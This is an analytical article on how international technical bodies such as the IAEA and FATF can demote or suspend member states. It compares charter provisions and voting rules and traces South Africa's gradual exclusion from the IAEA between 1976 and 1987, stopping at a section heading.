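# Suspending Member States from Technical Bodies: FATF, the IAEA and Related Agencies

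## What technical bodies do and what it means to demote a member

A technical body is an international organisation or forum that mainly does expert work, such as setting standards, inspecting facilities, evaluating countries or giving technical help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and checks whether countries meet them. Sometimes a member does something the others find intolerable, such as maintaining a system of racial rule or invading a neighbour, and they have to decide whether to take away some of its rights in the organisation. Demotion here covers any step from barring a state's officials from the chair to ending its membership. The harm each step does to the state depends on what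 membership gave it.

### The IAEA

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and had 181 member states in December 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Each has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the Conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects part of the Board of Governors, a smaller body that does most of the governing. The Board has grown from 23 seats to 35, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's history of the fights over its composition. The outgoing Board designates some of the next Board's members, chiefly the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with quotas for each region. The IAEA announced the latest eleven in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A state that belongs to no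 regional group cannot hold a seat. Mayhew counted 12 such members in September 2026, so a state can have a weak position in the IAEA without being punished.

Membership brings a vote, a chance of a Board seat and practical help. In September 1987 the Director General, Hans Blix, told the General Conference that in a year the IAEA provided training for about 650 fellows, put 1,200 experts in the field, supplied equipment worth 25 million dollars and ran 70 courses (IAEA, *Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Plenary Meeting*, 1988). In return a member pays dues, on a scale that follows the United Nations' own, and accepts safeguards on any project the IAEA helps with. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. If inspectors report a breach, the Board can make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has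 broken its safeguards obligations.

A state's duty to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors comes from separate agreements, not from joining the IAEA. Most states have signed these agreements because they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A state can therefore be a member while keeping some plants closed to inspectors, as South Africa did in 1987, and the IAEA can inspect plants in a state that is not a member. Ending membership is separate from ending inspections, though each may influence the other.

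### FATF

FATF is smaller and more loosely organized than the IAEA. The G7 governments founded it in 1989, and ministers welcomed Indonesia as its 40th member in a later declaration (FATF, 2024). The Plenary, which includes every member and meets at least three times a year, makes the decisions. Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), it decides by consensus, so a member has no vote to lose, as an IAEA member does, but can hold up a decision by objecting. The Plenary picks a President from among the members for a two-year term, and a Steering Group advises the President between meetings. Ministers meet every second year. At their latest meeting, in Washington in April 2026, they again promised to submit their own countries to peer assessment (*Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2026). The Mandate is not a treaty, and it states that it is not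 intended to create any legal rights or obligations.

A FATF member mainly gains a say in writing the rules. Its officials can attend every Plenary and working group, see and shape the drafts there, and serve as assessors in mutual evaluations, in which other members review how well a country applies the FATF standards. FATF itself provides little technical help, which the Mandate leaves largely to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A member must apply the standards in full, pay a share of the budget and undergo its own mutual evaluation, which FATF publishes. In the current round, according to FATF (2026), an evaluated country also receives a list of key actions to carry out within three years.

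Most governments have these duties without a seat at FATF. FATF and nine FATF-style regional bodies, each of which applies its standards in one region, form a network of more than 200 jurisdictions. A government in Africa or the Caribbean may face the same evaluation as a FATF member while having far less say over the standards. A member that FATF demotes moves towards that position, because it loses influence but keeps the duties.

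### The measures, from mildest to most severe

Members of a technical body can in principle choose from seven measures, but few bodies have all seven. The IAEA's Statute, for example, contains no power to expel a member.

1. Exclusion from leadership posts: the state can no longer chair meetings or hold office, though it still attends.
2. Loss of a governing seat: the state loses its say in the smaller body that runs affairs between general meetings.
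3. Rejection of credentials, the documents that prove a delegation's authority to represent its state: the state loses its voice and vote at that meeting.
4. Loss of assistance: the state loses materials, equipment, experts and training.
5. Loss of the vote for unpaid dues: the state can attend and speak but cannot vote until it pays or the other members make an exception.
6. Suspension: the state temporarily loses some or all rights of membership, while it remains a member and keeps its duties.
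7. Expulsion: the state loses membership itself and must apply again to return.

The order is only rough. In 1987 Nigeria was receiving IAEA help to eliminate the tsetse fly by releasing sterile insects, and it would probably have missed that assistance more than its one vote in the General Conference. A state with its own reactors and engineers might hardly notice the loss of assistance. Losing the vote over unpaid dues is also an odd item in the list, because it depends on the amount owed (at the IAEA, arrears equal to two years' contributions) rather than on a judgement of how the state has behaved.

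Members can also impose measures in stages. Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia* describes how, in June 2022, FATF barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles, from decisions on standards and from supplying assessors. FATF did not suspend Russia until February 2023, by which time Russia had already lost much of its influence.

### Membership and risk lists

FATF also publishes two lists of countries, which people often confuse with its membership decisions. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, the grey list covers jurisdictions under increased monitoring while they correct weaknesses in their controls, and the blacklist covers high-risk jurisdictions against which FATF calls for extra checks or countermeasures. In October 2026 the blacklist was North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary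 by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta. None of the three is a FATF member. Russia, whose suspension FATF had confirmed again that June, was not on the blacklist.

Suspension affects a government's place in FATF's meetings, while a listing affects how banks and regulators elsewhere treat the country's money. In North Korea's case, FATF asks other countries to make their banks end correspondent relationships, the arrangements through which one bank makes payments on behalf of another. FATF asks for much less with countries on the grey list. According to Finanssivalvonta, it does not require extra checks on these countries and only encourages its members to take its findings into account.

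Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia. In February 2025 a journalist asked FATF's President, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, about the difference between suspension and listing, and she answered that they were "independent processes" (O'Donoghue, 2025, *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia*). She said a country is listed because of deficiencies in its financial system. FATF can therefore suspend a member without listing it, and can keep a country that never joined on the blacklist for years.

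### The argument over politics

Governments have argued for decades about whether a technical body should demote a member for conduct outside its field, often citing universality and politicisation. Universality is the principle that every state should be able to take part in an organisation, whatever its government. Politicisation is the charge that governments are using a technical body for disputes outside its mandate. American delegates relied on both ideas at the IAEA's General Conference in September 1987, three months after the Board had recommended that the Conference suspend apartheid South Africa.

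On the Monday afternoon, US Energy Secretary John Herrington warned that a vote to exclude any member for political reasons would also be a vote "against nuclear safety and world peace", according to the official record, which gives the speeches in reported form. He argued that the Chernobyl accident of the year before had shown that nuclear safety could never be a purely national concern, and he asked delegates to reject anything that compromised their common work on it. He added that the IAEA was one of the few international bodies to have kept a technical character, and that its existence would no longer be justified if it became "another political tribune". Though he opposed exclusion on political grounds, Herrington told Reuters that he condemned apartheid, according to The Press' *Clash over S.A. at atomic agency talks* (1987).

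Other Western delegates added to the case against suspending South Africa in the Friday debate, which the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1988) covers. Richard Kennedy, for the United States, said the matter belonged in the UN General Assembly, which would leave the IAEA free for its nuclear work. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the twelve states of the European Community, feared that suspension would weaken the safeguards system and set a precedent that could endanger other countries' participation. The British delegate argued that South Africa would be even less likely to open its plants to inspectors if it were outside the IAEA.

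Rilwanu Lukman, Nigeria's Oil Minister, had already replied to most of this on the Monday, shortly after Herrington spoke. He said the IAEA's aims might be essentially technical, but it could not bury its head in the sand while political events affected its work. He called the distinction between technical and political questions "artificial and tendentious", according to the official record, or "artificial and only selfserving", according to Reuters. He said the South African government did not practise universality within its own borders, where it denied rights to 90 per cent of the population. He did not accept that the IAEA would lose its hold over South Africa, since "one could only lose what one in fact possessed". He said South Africa had developed its nuclear weapons capability as a member, and the IAEA already applied safeguards in some states that were not members.

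Herrington and Lukman were partly arguing about different proposals. Herrington spoke of exclusion for political reasons. Lukman gave two grounds: apartheid, and South Africa's refusal to place all its nuclear plants under safeguards when the General Conference asked it to. Safeguards are central to the IAEA's work, so the charge of politicisation does not fit the second ground well. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French veteran of the IAEA who had once chaired its Board, disputed even that ground. He told the same meeting that a state's decision to keep some activities outside safeguards might be regrettable but lay within its sovereignty, and did not justify discrimination.

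Demoting South Africa over apartheid is the harder case. Kennedy objected that Lukman's side had confused two meanings of universality. He seems right about the word, because in an international organisation it concerns which states may take part, not how a government treats its own citizens. But the Nigerian argument can rest instead on the moral claim that a government should not rely on a courtesy it refuses to its own people. Venezuela's delegate argued more narrowly than Lukman. He called South Africa "the exception which proved the rule" that technical bodies leave such matters alone, because it had made racism a constitutional principle. This argument fits a technical body's purpose better, but somebody still has to decide which state is the next exception, which is why the Europeans worried about precedent.

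Part of the dispute is about consequences, and evidence could in principle settle that part. Lukman fairly pointed out that South Africa's membership had not got its plants inspected, but this doesn't show that suspension would have done better or that things could not get worse. Blix, who had to run the organisation whatever the outcome, warned delegates on the same Monday that controversial votes damaged co-operation.

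Governments have taken different sides in different cases. The Soviet Union supported suspending South Africa in 1987, and an American official told Reuters that this was "baffling" from a country that still talked about non-proliferation and nuclear safety. In 2023 FATF suspended Russia by consensus, and the United States was among the members that agreed. A government's positions in the two cases may still be consistent, because FATF chooses its members and the case for universal membership is therefore weaker there than at the IAEA. In the statement announcing the suspension, which it reissued a year later (FATF 2024), FATF also described Russia's conduct as a breach of its core principles on the safety and integrity of the financial system.

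## Finding the legal power in the charter

IAEA members who want to demote a state must find the power to do so in the agency's Statute, which governments signed in October 1956. It provides two penalties. Under Article XII, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance to a state that breaks its safeguards obligations. Under Article XIX, a state can lose rights of membership if it owes the agency too much money or has persistently broken the rules. Each penalty has its own conditions and is decided by a different body, so a state may be liable to one but not the other.

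### What follows a breach of safeguards

Article XII.C sets out a sequence of steps.

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
2. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
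4. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail or suspend its assistance, call for the return of materials and equipment, or do both.
5. The IAEA may also suspend the state from the rights of membership, in accordance with Article XIX.

Once the Board has made its finding, it must call for a remedy and report the case to the United Nations. Any further step is optional, so the Board can report a case without imposing a penalty of its own. The Statute does not define a "reasonable time" for the remedy. The Board decides these questions by a simple majority of those voting, with a quorum of two-thirds, or 24 of its 35 members. In theory, 13 governments could cut off a state's assistance if only 24 members attended. The Board may stop the IAEA's own assistance and also direct a member to stop theirs.

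Article XII.A.7 gives the IAEA nearly the same power in slightly stronger words. The Agency may "terminate" assistance as well as suspend it, and may "withdraw" equipment, whereas Article XII.C lets the Board "call for" its return. Both clauses concern a "recipient State". The drafters evidently had in mind a country that got its uranium and reactors through the IAEA. Such a country would lose much more than one that built its own plants and has little to return.

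Article III.C limits the Board's grounds for cutting off assistance. Under it, the IAEA must not subject assistance to political, economic, military or other conditions "incompatible with the provisions of this Statute". A requirement to accept safeguards on a project is clearly compatible, since the Statute itself imposes it. A demand that the state withdraw its army from a neighbour's territory looks much more doubtful. A lawyer could argue that a condition in aid of peace is compatible with the Statute because Article III.B.1 requires the IAEA to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the United Nations. The wording leaves room for that argument, but accepting it would leave Article III.C with very little effect, because a government can present almost any political demand as a contribution to peace. Article III.C also restricts only conditions on assistance, so it has no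 bearing on a state's vote.

### Losing the vote over unpaid dues

Under Article XIX.A of the IAEA Statute, a member automatically loses its vote once its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due from it for the preceding two years. No proposal or decision is needed. The General Conference may still let the member vote if it is satisfied that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

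Take a member that owes 1 million dollars a year and decides to pay as little as it can while keeping its vote.

| Moment | Falls due | Pays | Total owed | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| End of year 2 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 | No |
| Just before the Conference | 0 | 1 | 1,999,999 | Yes |
| End of year 3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,999,999 | No |
| Just before the next Conference | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,999 | Yes |

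Paying a single dollar restores the member's vote the first time, but from the third year on the member has to pay a full year's dues every year to keep its arrears below the threshold. It gains the indefinite use of almost 2 million dollars that it owes the IAEA, and it can choose when to pay.

South Africa seems to have understood how to avoid the penalty for arrears. In October 1986 India's delegate, Hiremath, complained to the General Conference that South Africa had once more escaped the arrears rule by paying "a carefully calculated part of its arrears just in time", according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Second Plenary Meeting* (1987). He wanted the Conference to use Article XIX.B instead. The arrears rule is a weak response to bad conduct because a state can end the penalty whenever it chooses by paying, without changing anything else it does.

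Similar manoeuvres are still possible at the World Health Organization (WHO), where members' votes also depend on their dues. Iran, with 3.29 million dollars in arrears, was on the list of states due to lose their votes when the WHO's Assembly met in 2026, but came off it after a payment that officials described only as "sufficient", according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). The committee that considered Iran's arrears also agreed, without debate, that the United States would lose its vote from May 2027 if about 280 million dollars in dues for 2024 and 2025 remained unpaid. The United States announced in January 2025 that it was leaving, and says it has already left. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that the WHO still regarded it as a member because, when it joined in 1948, it made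 its right to withdraw conditional on paying its dues.

### Suspension for persistent violation

Article XIX.B is the only clause that lets IAEA members take away a state's membership rights in general. The General Conference may suspend a member that "has persistently violated the provisions of this Statute", or of any agreement it has made under the Statute, if the Board recommends suspension and two-thirds of those voting agree.

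The word "persistently" rules out suspension for a single breach, however serious, but the Statute gives no guidance on how many breaches are enough or over what period. A finding of non-compliance in a safeguards case can also lead to suspension, but only "in accordance with article XIX", which is naturally read to mean that the non-compliance must persist.

The state must also have violated the IAEA's own rules. A state that repeatedly breaks its safeguards agreement meets this test, because the Statute authorises the IAEA to make such agreements. A state that invades a neighbour may have violated the UN Charter without violating any duty it owes under the Statute. Kennedy, the American delegate, read the clause this narrowly when he opposed the move against South Africa in 1986.

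The General Conference cannot suspend a member without the Board's recommendation. It can ask for one, but a majority of governors can refuse. The Conference does not elect all the governors, so opinion on the Board may differ considerably from opinion in the Conference. If the Board wants to act, the process can be quick. Under the IAEA's *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference*, the Board can request a special session, and the Director General need give members only thirty days' notice.

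The two-thirds majority is of members "present and voting", which means only those who cast a valid vote for or against. Abstentions are not counted, so a proposal to suspend can pass with the votes of a minority of the membership. Suppose that 150 of the IAEA's 181 members attend, and that 60 vote for suspension, 28 vote against and 62 abstain. Only 88 votes count, so the proposal needs 59 and passes with 60, which is 40 per cent of the members attending and a third of the whole membership.

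Under this rule, the votes in favour must be at least double the votes against, and abstentions do not count. In the example, three of the 62 abstainers could have blocked the suspension by voting against it, since the proposal would then have needed 61 votes. The actual vote in October 1986, on a resolution asking the Board to consider recommending South Africa's suspension, was 66 to 26 with 3 abstentions. That resolution needed only a simple majority, but the 66 votes would also have met a two-thirds requirement, which would have been 62.

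Three lesser rules could decide a close vote. The state facing suspension may vote on the proposal unless it has already lost its vote over arrears. An amendment to the proposal, such as one to suspend only some rights, also needs a two-thirds majority. If the proposal fails, the Conference cannot reconsider it at the same session unless two-thirds of those voting agree.

### What a suspended state loses and what it still owes

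The IAEA Statute does not list the "privileges and rights" that a suspended member loses. In September 1988 Mexico's delegate, on behalf of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked how suspension differed from expulsion and how a suspended state would get its rights back. The IAEA answered with a two-page paper, *Legal Opinion on the Suspension of a Member State* (1988).

The lawyers began with rights that the Statute clearly ties to membership. A suspended state could not be represented or vote at the General Conference, or stand for election to the Board. It would receive no technical or financial assistance, and the secretariat would stop sending it the reports and documents that members routinely get. The lawyers then added some commercial and professional benefits that they inferred from the IAEA's practice and earlier Conference decisions: research contracts, sales of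 equipment and materials to the IAEA, and the hosting of its meetings. They mentioned only election to the Board, but states can also join it by designation. Suspension would presumably prevent that too, since only members can be designated.

A suspended state must still pay its assessed share of the budget and give the IAEA the legal capacity, privileges and immunities it needs to work in the country. According to the opinion, the state's obligations continue because Article XIX.B concerns rights and does not mention obligations.

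The lawyers pointed out that safeguards agreements also survive suspension because they have never depended on membership, so the legal basis for inspections does not change. Suspension also has no legal effect on the state's participation in treaties concluded under the IAEA's auspices.

This partly answers the fear, which Western delegates had voiced in October 1986 and again in 1987, that suspending South Africa would weaken the safeguards system. Suspension would not have legally released South Africa from any inspection. But the delegates also worried about how South Africa would respond, which a legal opinion cannot settle. A suspended state may become less willing to accept new inspections. It may also withdraw, which Article XVIII.D allows any member to do by written notice. A state that withdraws remains bound by its commitments under IAEA projects and owes its dues for that year,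 but not for later years.

The opinion did not discuss a delayed effect of the duty to pay. The arrears rule gives a suspended state no immediate reason to pay, because it has no vote to lose. But if the state pays nothing for two years, it will owe enough to fall under Article XIX.A, and when the Conference lifts the suspension, it will still have no vote until it pays or obtains an exception.

The lawyers treated suspension as temporary by definition. They saw it as added pressure on a state to comply with the Statute, so the members could lift it once the reasons for it no longer applied.

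The Statute contains no procedure for lifting a suspension, so the opinion relies on analogy. Because the Board and the Conference must both act to suspend a member, "it could be assumed" that both must act to restore it. Restoration is not on the list of decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the default is a simple majority. The lawyers noted that the rules also allow the Conference to add questions to that list by a simple majority.

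On this reading, restoring a member is easier than suspending it, at least in the Conference. A state could lose its rights by 80 votes to 40 and regain them later by 61 to 59. The Board may be the harder obstacle, because a majority there against the state could keep the question from reaching the Conference. On the day of the suspension, when feeling against the state is strongest, members who wanted to make restoration difficult could add it to the list of questions that require a two-thirds majority. That protection would be weak, because a later Conference can amend its own rules by a simple majority.

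The opinion is not binding, and its main conclusions are hedged with "could". If a suspended state disputed them, Article XVII provides two routes to the International Court of Justice. A dispute that negotiation does not resolve goes to the court unless the parties agree on another way to settle it. The Board or the Conference can also ask the court for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation.

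The lawyers also confirmed that the Statute does not provide for expulsion. To add that power, members would have to amend the Statute, which takes a two-thirds vote in the Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members (121 of 181) through their own constitutional procedures.

### How other charters handle the same problem

Drafters elsewhere have made different choices, and the wording often decides which kinds of conduct a body can respond to at all.

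Article 5 of the United Nations Charter allows the General Assembly to suspend a member against which the Security Council has taken preventive or enforcement action. Article 6 allows it to expel a member that has "persistently violated the Principles" of the Charter. The IAEA uses a very similar test for suspension, a lesser penalty. Both UN measures need a Security Council recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Only the Council can restore a suspended member's rights.

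The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves the political judgement to the UN. Its members approved an amendment, Article 93 bis, in 1947, and it came into force in 1961 for the states that had ratified it, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Protocol relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1961). A state that the UN expels automatically leaves ICAO as well, unless the General Assembly recommends otherwise. A state also leaves automatically if the General Assembly recommends barring its government from international agencies linked to the UN. If the UN suspends a member and asks ICAO to do the same, ICAO must comply. Aviation officials therefore avoid an argument about politics, but they cannot act under this article until the UN does. A General Assembly recommendation is the easier route because it doesn't depend on the Security Council,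 where a permanent member could veto it.

ICAO has a separate power for disputes between its members. Under Article 88, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes, the Assembly "shall suspend" the voting power of a state in default. The wording is mandatory, but in a summary for the public ICAO writes that states "may" do this.

Of these charters, the Chemical Weapons Convention ties suspension most closely to a body's technical work. The treaty's members make up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article XII, the OPCW's Executive Council first asks a state to correct a compliance problem by a certain date. If the state misses the date, the Council can recommend that the Conference of all members restrict or suspend the state's rights until it takes the necessary action. This test is easier to apply than "persistently violated" because everyone can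 see whether a deadline has passed, and the state knows from the start what it must do to return. Members can also remove only some rights, which allows a measured response.

The OPCW's voting rules are stricter than the IAEA's at the first stage. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires two-thirds of all 41 Council members, or 28 votes, for a decision of substance, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference must then seek consensus for 24 hours before it can vote, and it needs two-thirds of those voting. The same article forbids the members to deprive any state of its membership, which is a firmer bar than the IAEA's lack of an expulsion clause. The ban makes sense because every party to the Convention is automatically a member of the OPCW. A party outside the organisation would still have duties under the treaty but no place in the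 body that verifies them.

The WHO has the loosest test for suspending a member. Under Article 7 of its Constitution, reprinted in the WHO's *Basic Documents* (2020), the World Health Assembly may suspend a member's "voting privileges and services" for unpaid dues or "in other exceptional circumstances". Nothing in the article limits those circumstances to health. In May 1965 the Assembly adopted a longer version, which the American Society of International Law published that year as *Amendment to W.H.O. Constitution (Voting and financial obligations; suspension for racial discrimination)* (1965). More than half a century later it had not come into force. This suggests it is much easier to assemble a majority against a particular kind of conduct than to get enough governments to accept a treaty amendment against it.

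Two of the oldest technical bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Universal Postal Union (UPU), have no clause under which members could suspend a state for starting a war. The membership article of the ITU's constitution opens with the "principle of universality". An ITU member can lose its vote if it is two years behind with its dues, or if it signed the constitution but did not ratify it in time. In the second case, its other rights expressly continue. The UPU's *General Regulations* give each member one vote, subject to sanctions, and an earlier edition listed "automatic sanctions" in the chapter on finance.

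| Body or treaty | Grounds | Who decides | Majority | Expulsion | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Persistent violation of the Statute or of agreements under it; two years' arrears (vote only) | General Conference, if the Board recommends it; automatic for arrears | Two-thirds of those voting | No clause | No clause; probably Board and Conference together |
| United Nations | Security Council preventive or enforcement action | General Assembly, if the Security Council recommends it | Two-thirds in the Assembly; veto in the Council | Yes, for persistent violation of the Charter's Principles | Security Council |
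| Chemical Weapons Convention | Failure to meet a compliance request on time; two years' arrears (vote only) | Conference, if the Executive Council recommends it; automatic for arrears | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting | Forbidden | When the state takes the action needed to conform |
| WHO | Unpaid dues or "other exceptional circumstances" | World Health Assembly | Article 7 sets none | No clause | World Health Assembly |
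| ICAO | UN suspension followed by a UN request; default in a dispute (vote only) | UN in the first case, ICAO Assembly in the second | No ICAO vote needed after UN action | Yes, automatic after UN action | After expulsion: application, UN General Assembly approval and a majority of the ICAO Council |
| ITU | Two years' arrears or failure to ratify (vote only) | Automatic | None needed | No clause | Payment or ratification |
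| UPU | Unpaid dues (vote) | Automatic | None needed | No clause | Settlement of the debt |
| FATF | No treaty test; members' political commitments | Plenary | Consensus | No treaty clause; a matter for the Plenary | A matter for the Plenary |

FATF belongs in the table only with a qualification, because its Mandate is not a treaty. Its members had no equivalent of Article XIX.B to satisfy when they suspended Russia. They therefore have more freedom than the members of any other body in the table. They can respond to conduct that no drafter foresaw and choose how many of a member's rights to suspend.

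The same freedom leaves a demoted FATF member with less protection. It has no statutory test to argue over and no equivalent of the IAEA's route to the International Court of Justice. Its return may also be difficult, because FATF decides by consensus and a single determined member could hold it up. A state suspended from the IAEA would probably need only majorities on the Board and in the Conference.

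## Testing political grounds: South Africa at the IAEA

By June 1987, the IAEA's Board had recommended, largely on political grounds, that South Africa be suspended for persistent violation. Suspension then needed only a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, but the Conference put off the decision three years running and never took it. By then South Africa had lost many of the practical benefits of membership through smaller steps, none of which required anyone to prove a violation.

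South Africa had helped found the IAEA in 1957 and was the leading nuclear country in Africa. Its white minority ruled under apartheid, and the country illegally occupied neighbouring Namibia and exploited the uranium there. South Africa's atomic energy authority approved early work on nuclear weapons in 1971, according to the Nuclear Museum, while the country still sat on the IAEA's Board.

### Losing the Board seat, 1976–1977

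African members first challenged South Africa's seat on the Board, which it held by annual designation as the region's most advanced nuclear country. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review this designation. The two main complaints in the resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), were that South Africa persistently violated the UN Charter and that it could not represent Africa when no other African country worked with it on nuclear energy.

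In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead. Formally it chose Egypt as the most advanced member in Africa, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1986), a report the Board and the Director General later sent to the Conference. That is hard to believe on technical grounds. Egypt had one small research reactor, while South Africa had a research reactor, a large uranium industry and a pilot uranium enrichment plant, and was buying two power reactors from France.

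The method suited South Africa's opponents because the governors did not have to find that the country had broken any rule. A South African delegate later complained that his country had been "expelled" from the Board. Sudan's delegate replied that South Africa "had taken sides against all of Africa" and so was not fit to represent the continent. The grounds fit the measure better here than anywhere else in the affair, because a country that none of its neighbours will work with is a poor choice to represent them, whether or not the agency should judge its domestic policies.

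### Exclusion from the 1979 Conference

The next General Conference dispute took place in New Delhi in December 1979, when Nigeria objected to South Africa's credentials. The General Committee, which examines credentials, was split six to six without its Indian chairman, Homi Sethna. Sethna wanted to reject the credentials, but some members said that the chairman had no vote. He offered to let another Indian delegate vote in his place, but the committee refused. He then asked the American delegate to preside during the vote, but the American declined. Sethna reported to the full Conference that seven members supported Nigeria and six did not, according to the IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1979).

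Before the Conference debated the matter, Director General Sigvard Eklund asked "with reluctance" to speak. His speech is in the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980). He listed the inspections the agency had in South Africa and those it hoped to gain. Inspectors already visited the only operating reactor and would visit the two French-built power reactors when these started up. The agency had also begun to discuss safeguards for a commercial enrichment plant that South Africa planned to build, since enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The talks did not cover the pilot enrichment plant, which was already running. But Eklund thought South Africa might still join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would open every plant to inspectors, and he had visited the country twice with that aim. He asked delegates to remember all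 this before taking a decision that might affect South Africa's position.

Pakistan's delegate, Sattar, rejected that reasoning. Governments had condemned apartheid in many other international meetings. He said that making an exception at the IAEA so that South Africa would keep honouring its obligations as a member would be "tantamount to acquiescence in blackmail".

Sattar had identified a real problem, because an agency that never penalises members whose cooperation it needs gives the most protection to those with the most dangerous plants closed to inspectors. But Eklund was describing a risk, not relaying a threat from South Africa. That risk would fall mostly on South Africa's neighbours, and African governments had evidently weighed it differently from Eklund, since Zambia and Tanzania were among those that voted with Nigeria.

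Opponents of exclusion argued mainly about procedure. Ireland's delegate, speaking for the European Community, said that the Conference only had to check whether credentials met the formal requirements of Rule 27, and that South Africa's plainly did. De Villiers, the South African delegate, pointed out that the same authorities had issued his country's credentials for the previous 22 annual sessions. The South African government did not represent the country's people, as Egypt and India had already argued, but several of the governments voting to exclude it had never faced a free election either, and nobody questioned their credentials.

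Finland's delegate, Korhonen, made the most serious objection. He said that rejecting the credentials was "tantamount to suspending the rights of membership", which the Conference could do only under Article XIX. He overstated this slightly, since the decision applied to a single session and South Africa kept other rights, including access to meetings open to all members. India's delegate was also right that nobody was proposing to expel it. But a seat and a vote at the Conference are among the main rights that suspension removes. South Africa's opponents challenged its credentials and so avoided the need for a Board recommendation, a two-thirds majority and a finding of persistent violation. If those protections are worth having, a majority should not be able to bypass them by challenging valid credentials.

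The Conference rejected South Africa's credentials by 49 votes to 24, with 9 abstentions. South Africa had asked for the roll call and voted against its own exclusion. Rejection required only a simple majority, but the result would also have met a two-thirds requirement (48.7 of the 73 votes cast). It would have fallen short of two-thirds if one supporter had voted the other way.

Although the rejection covered only that session, South Africa had not tried to attend another by 1986. In September 1981 the Board also removed it from the Committee on Assurances of Supply, a group concerned with nuclear trade. By 1986 South Africa had no research contracts with the IAEA and received no technical assistance from it, though it still went to some technical meetings. Cuba's delegate later argued that suspension would merely "legalize action which was already being taken in practice".

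South Africa nevertheless took care not to lose its vote for unpaid dues. Figures in the 1986 report support India's complaint about South Africa's carefully calculated payments. South Africa owed 624,047 dollars at the end of 1985 and then arranged to pay 137,763, which would leave 486,284. Its dues for 1986 were 247,541 dollars, or 495,082 for two years at that rate. If its dues in the two preceding years were similar, the payment would have put its debt less than 9,000 dollars below the level at which it would lose its vote.

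### The move to suspend, 1985–1987

In September 1985 the General Conference called on members to end all nuclear cooperation with South Africa. The vote was 88 to 0, with the United States, Britain and 17 other countries abstaining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Atom Agency Asks End to Nuclear Ties With S. Africa*. The Conference also asked the Board to recommend "appropriate action" if South Africa did not comply within a year. A year later the Board made no recommendation. It sent the Conference the records of its discussions and left the decision to the delegates.

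The African group then made the case for suspension in a 1986 IAEA resolution, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*. In paragraph 11 the Conference declared that South Africa's policies were a persistent violation of the Statute. In paragraph 12 it asked the Board to consider recommending suspension in 1987 if South Africa had not changed course by then. An earlier draft had asked the Board to recommend suspension. Kennedy, the American delegate, objected that the Conference could not impose a judgement on the Board, and Tunisia's delegate inserted the words "consider recommending".

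The resolution passed by 66 to 26, but the vote is a poor guide to how many states would have supported suspension. According to the IAEA record, Uruguay's delegate said he could vote in favour only because of the softer wording in paragraph 12. The call for suspension had also lost the African states some sympathy. The United States and Britain, which had abstained on the 1985 sanctions, now voted against. Norway's delegate said that the five Nordic countries would have supported the resolution without paragraphs 11 and 12.

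Feelings in the hall were strong enough to threaten the agency's inspections in other countries. Iran's delegate said he would propose withholding the safeguards department's budget if all South Africa's plants were not under safeguards within a year.

South Africa and the IAEA were meanwhile negotiating safeguards for a new "semi-commercial" enrichment plant, and the United Nations' *Nuclear capability of South Africa* (1987) includes their correspondence. South Africa had submitted its own draft agreement in August 1986. Hans Blix, Eklund's successor, understood the draft to give South Africa the right to end inspections if the IAEA curtailed any of the country's membership rights. Eklund had raised the possibility that the agency would lose inspections if it excluded South Africa, and South Africa was now seeking an agreement that would allow it to respond that way.

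Blix told South Africa in March 1987 that the Board was unlikely to accept such a clause. He suggested that it join the NPT instead, which would meet two of its other demands: the right to withdraw material for military uses other than explosives, and the right to leave if its supreme interests were in danger. South Africa maintained that an acceptable agreement on the plant would be a first step towards considering the treaty. It also denied that the IAEA could demand anything of a member beyond respect for the Statute and for agreements the member had signed.

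On 12 June 1987 the Board recommended suspending South Africa until it complied with the Conference's resolutions and behaved in accordance with the UN Charter. Opening its nuclear plants to inspection would therefore not have been enough to restore its rights. The UN report reprints the recommendation without the vote, but Australia's delegate later told the Conference that his country had voted against it.

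### President Botha's offer and the three deferrals

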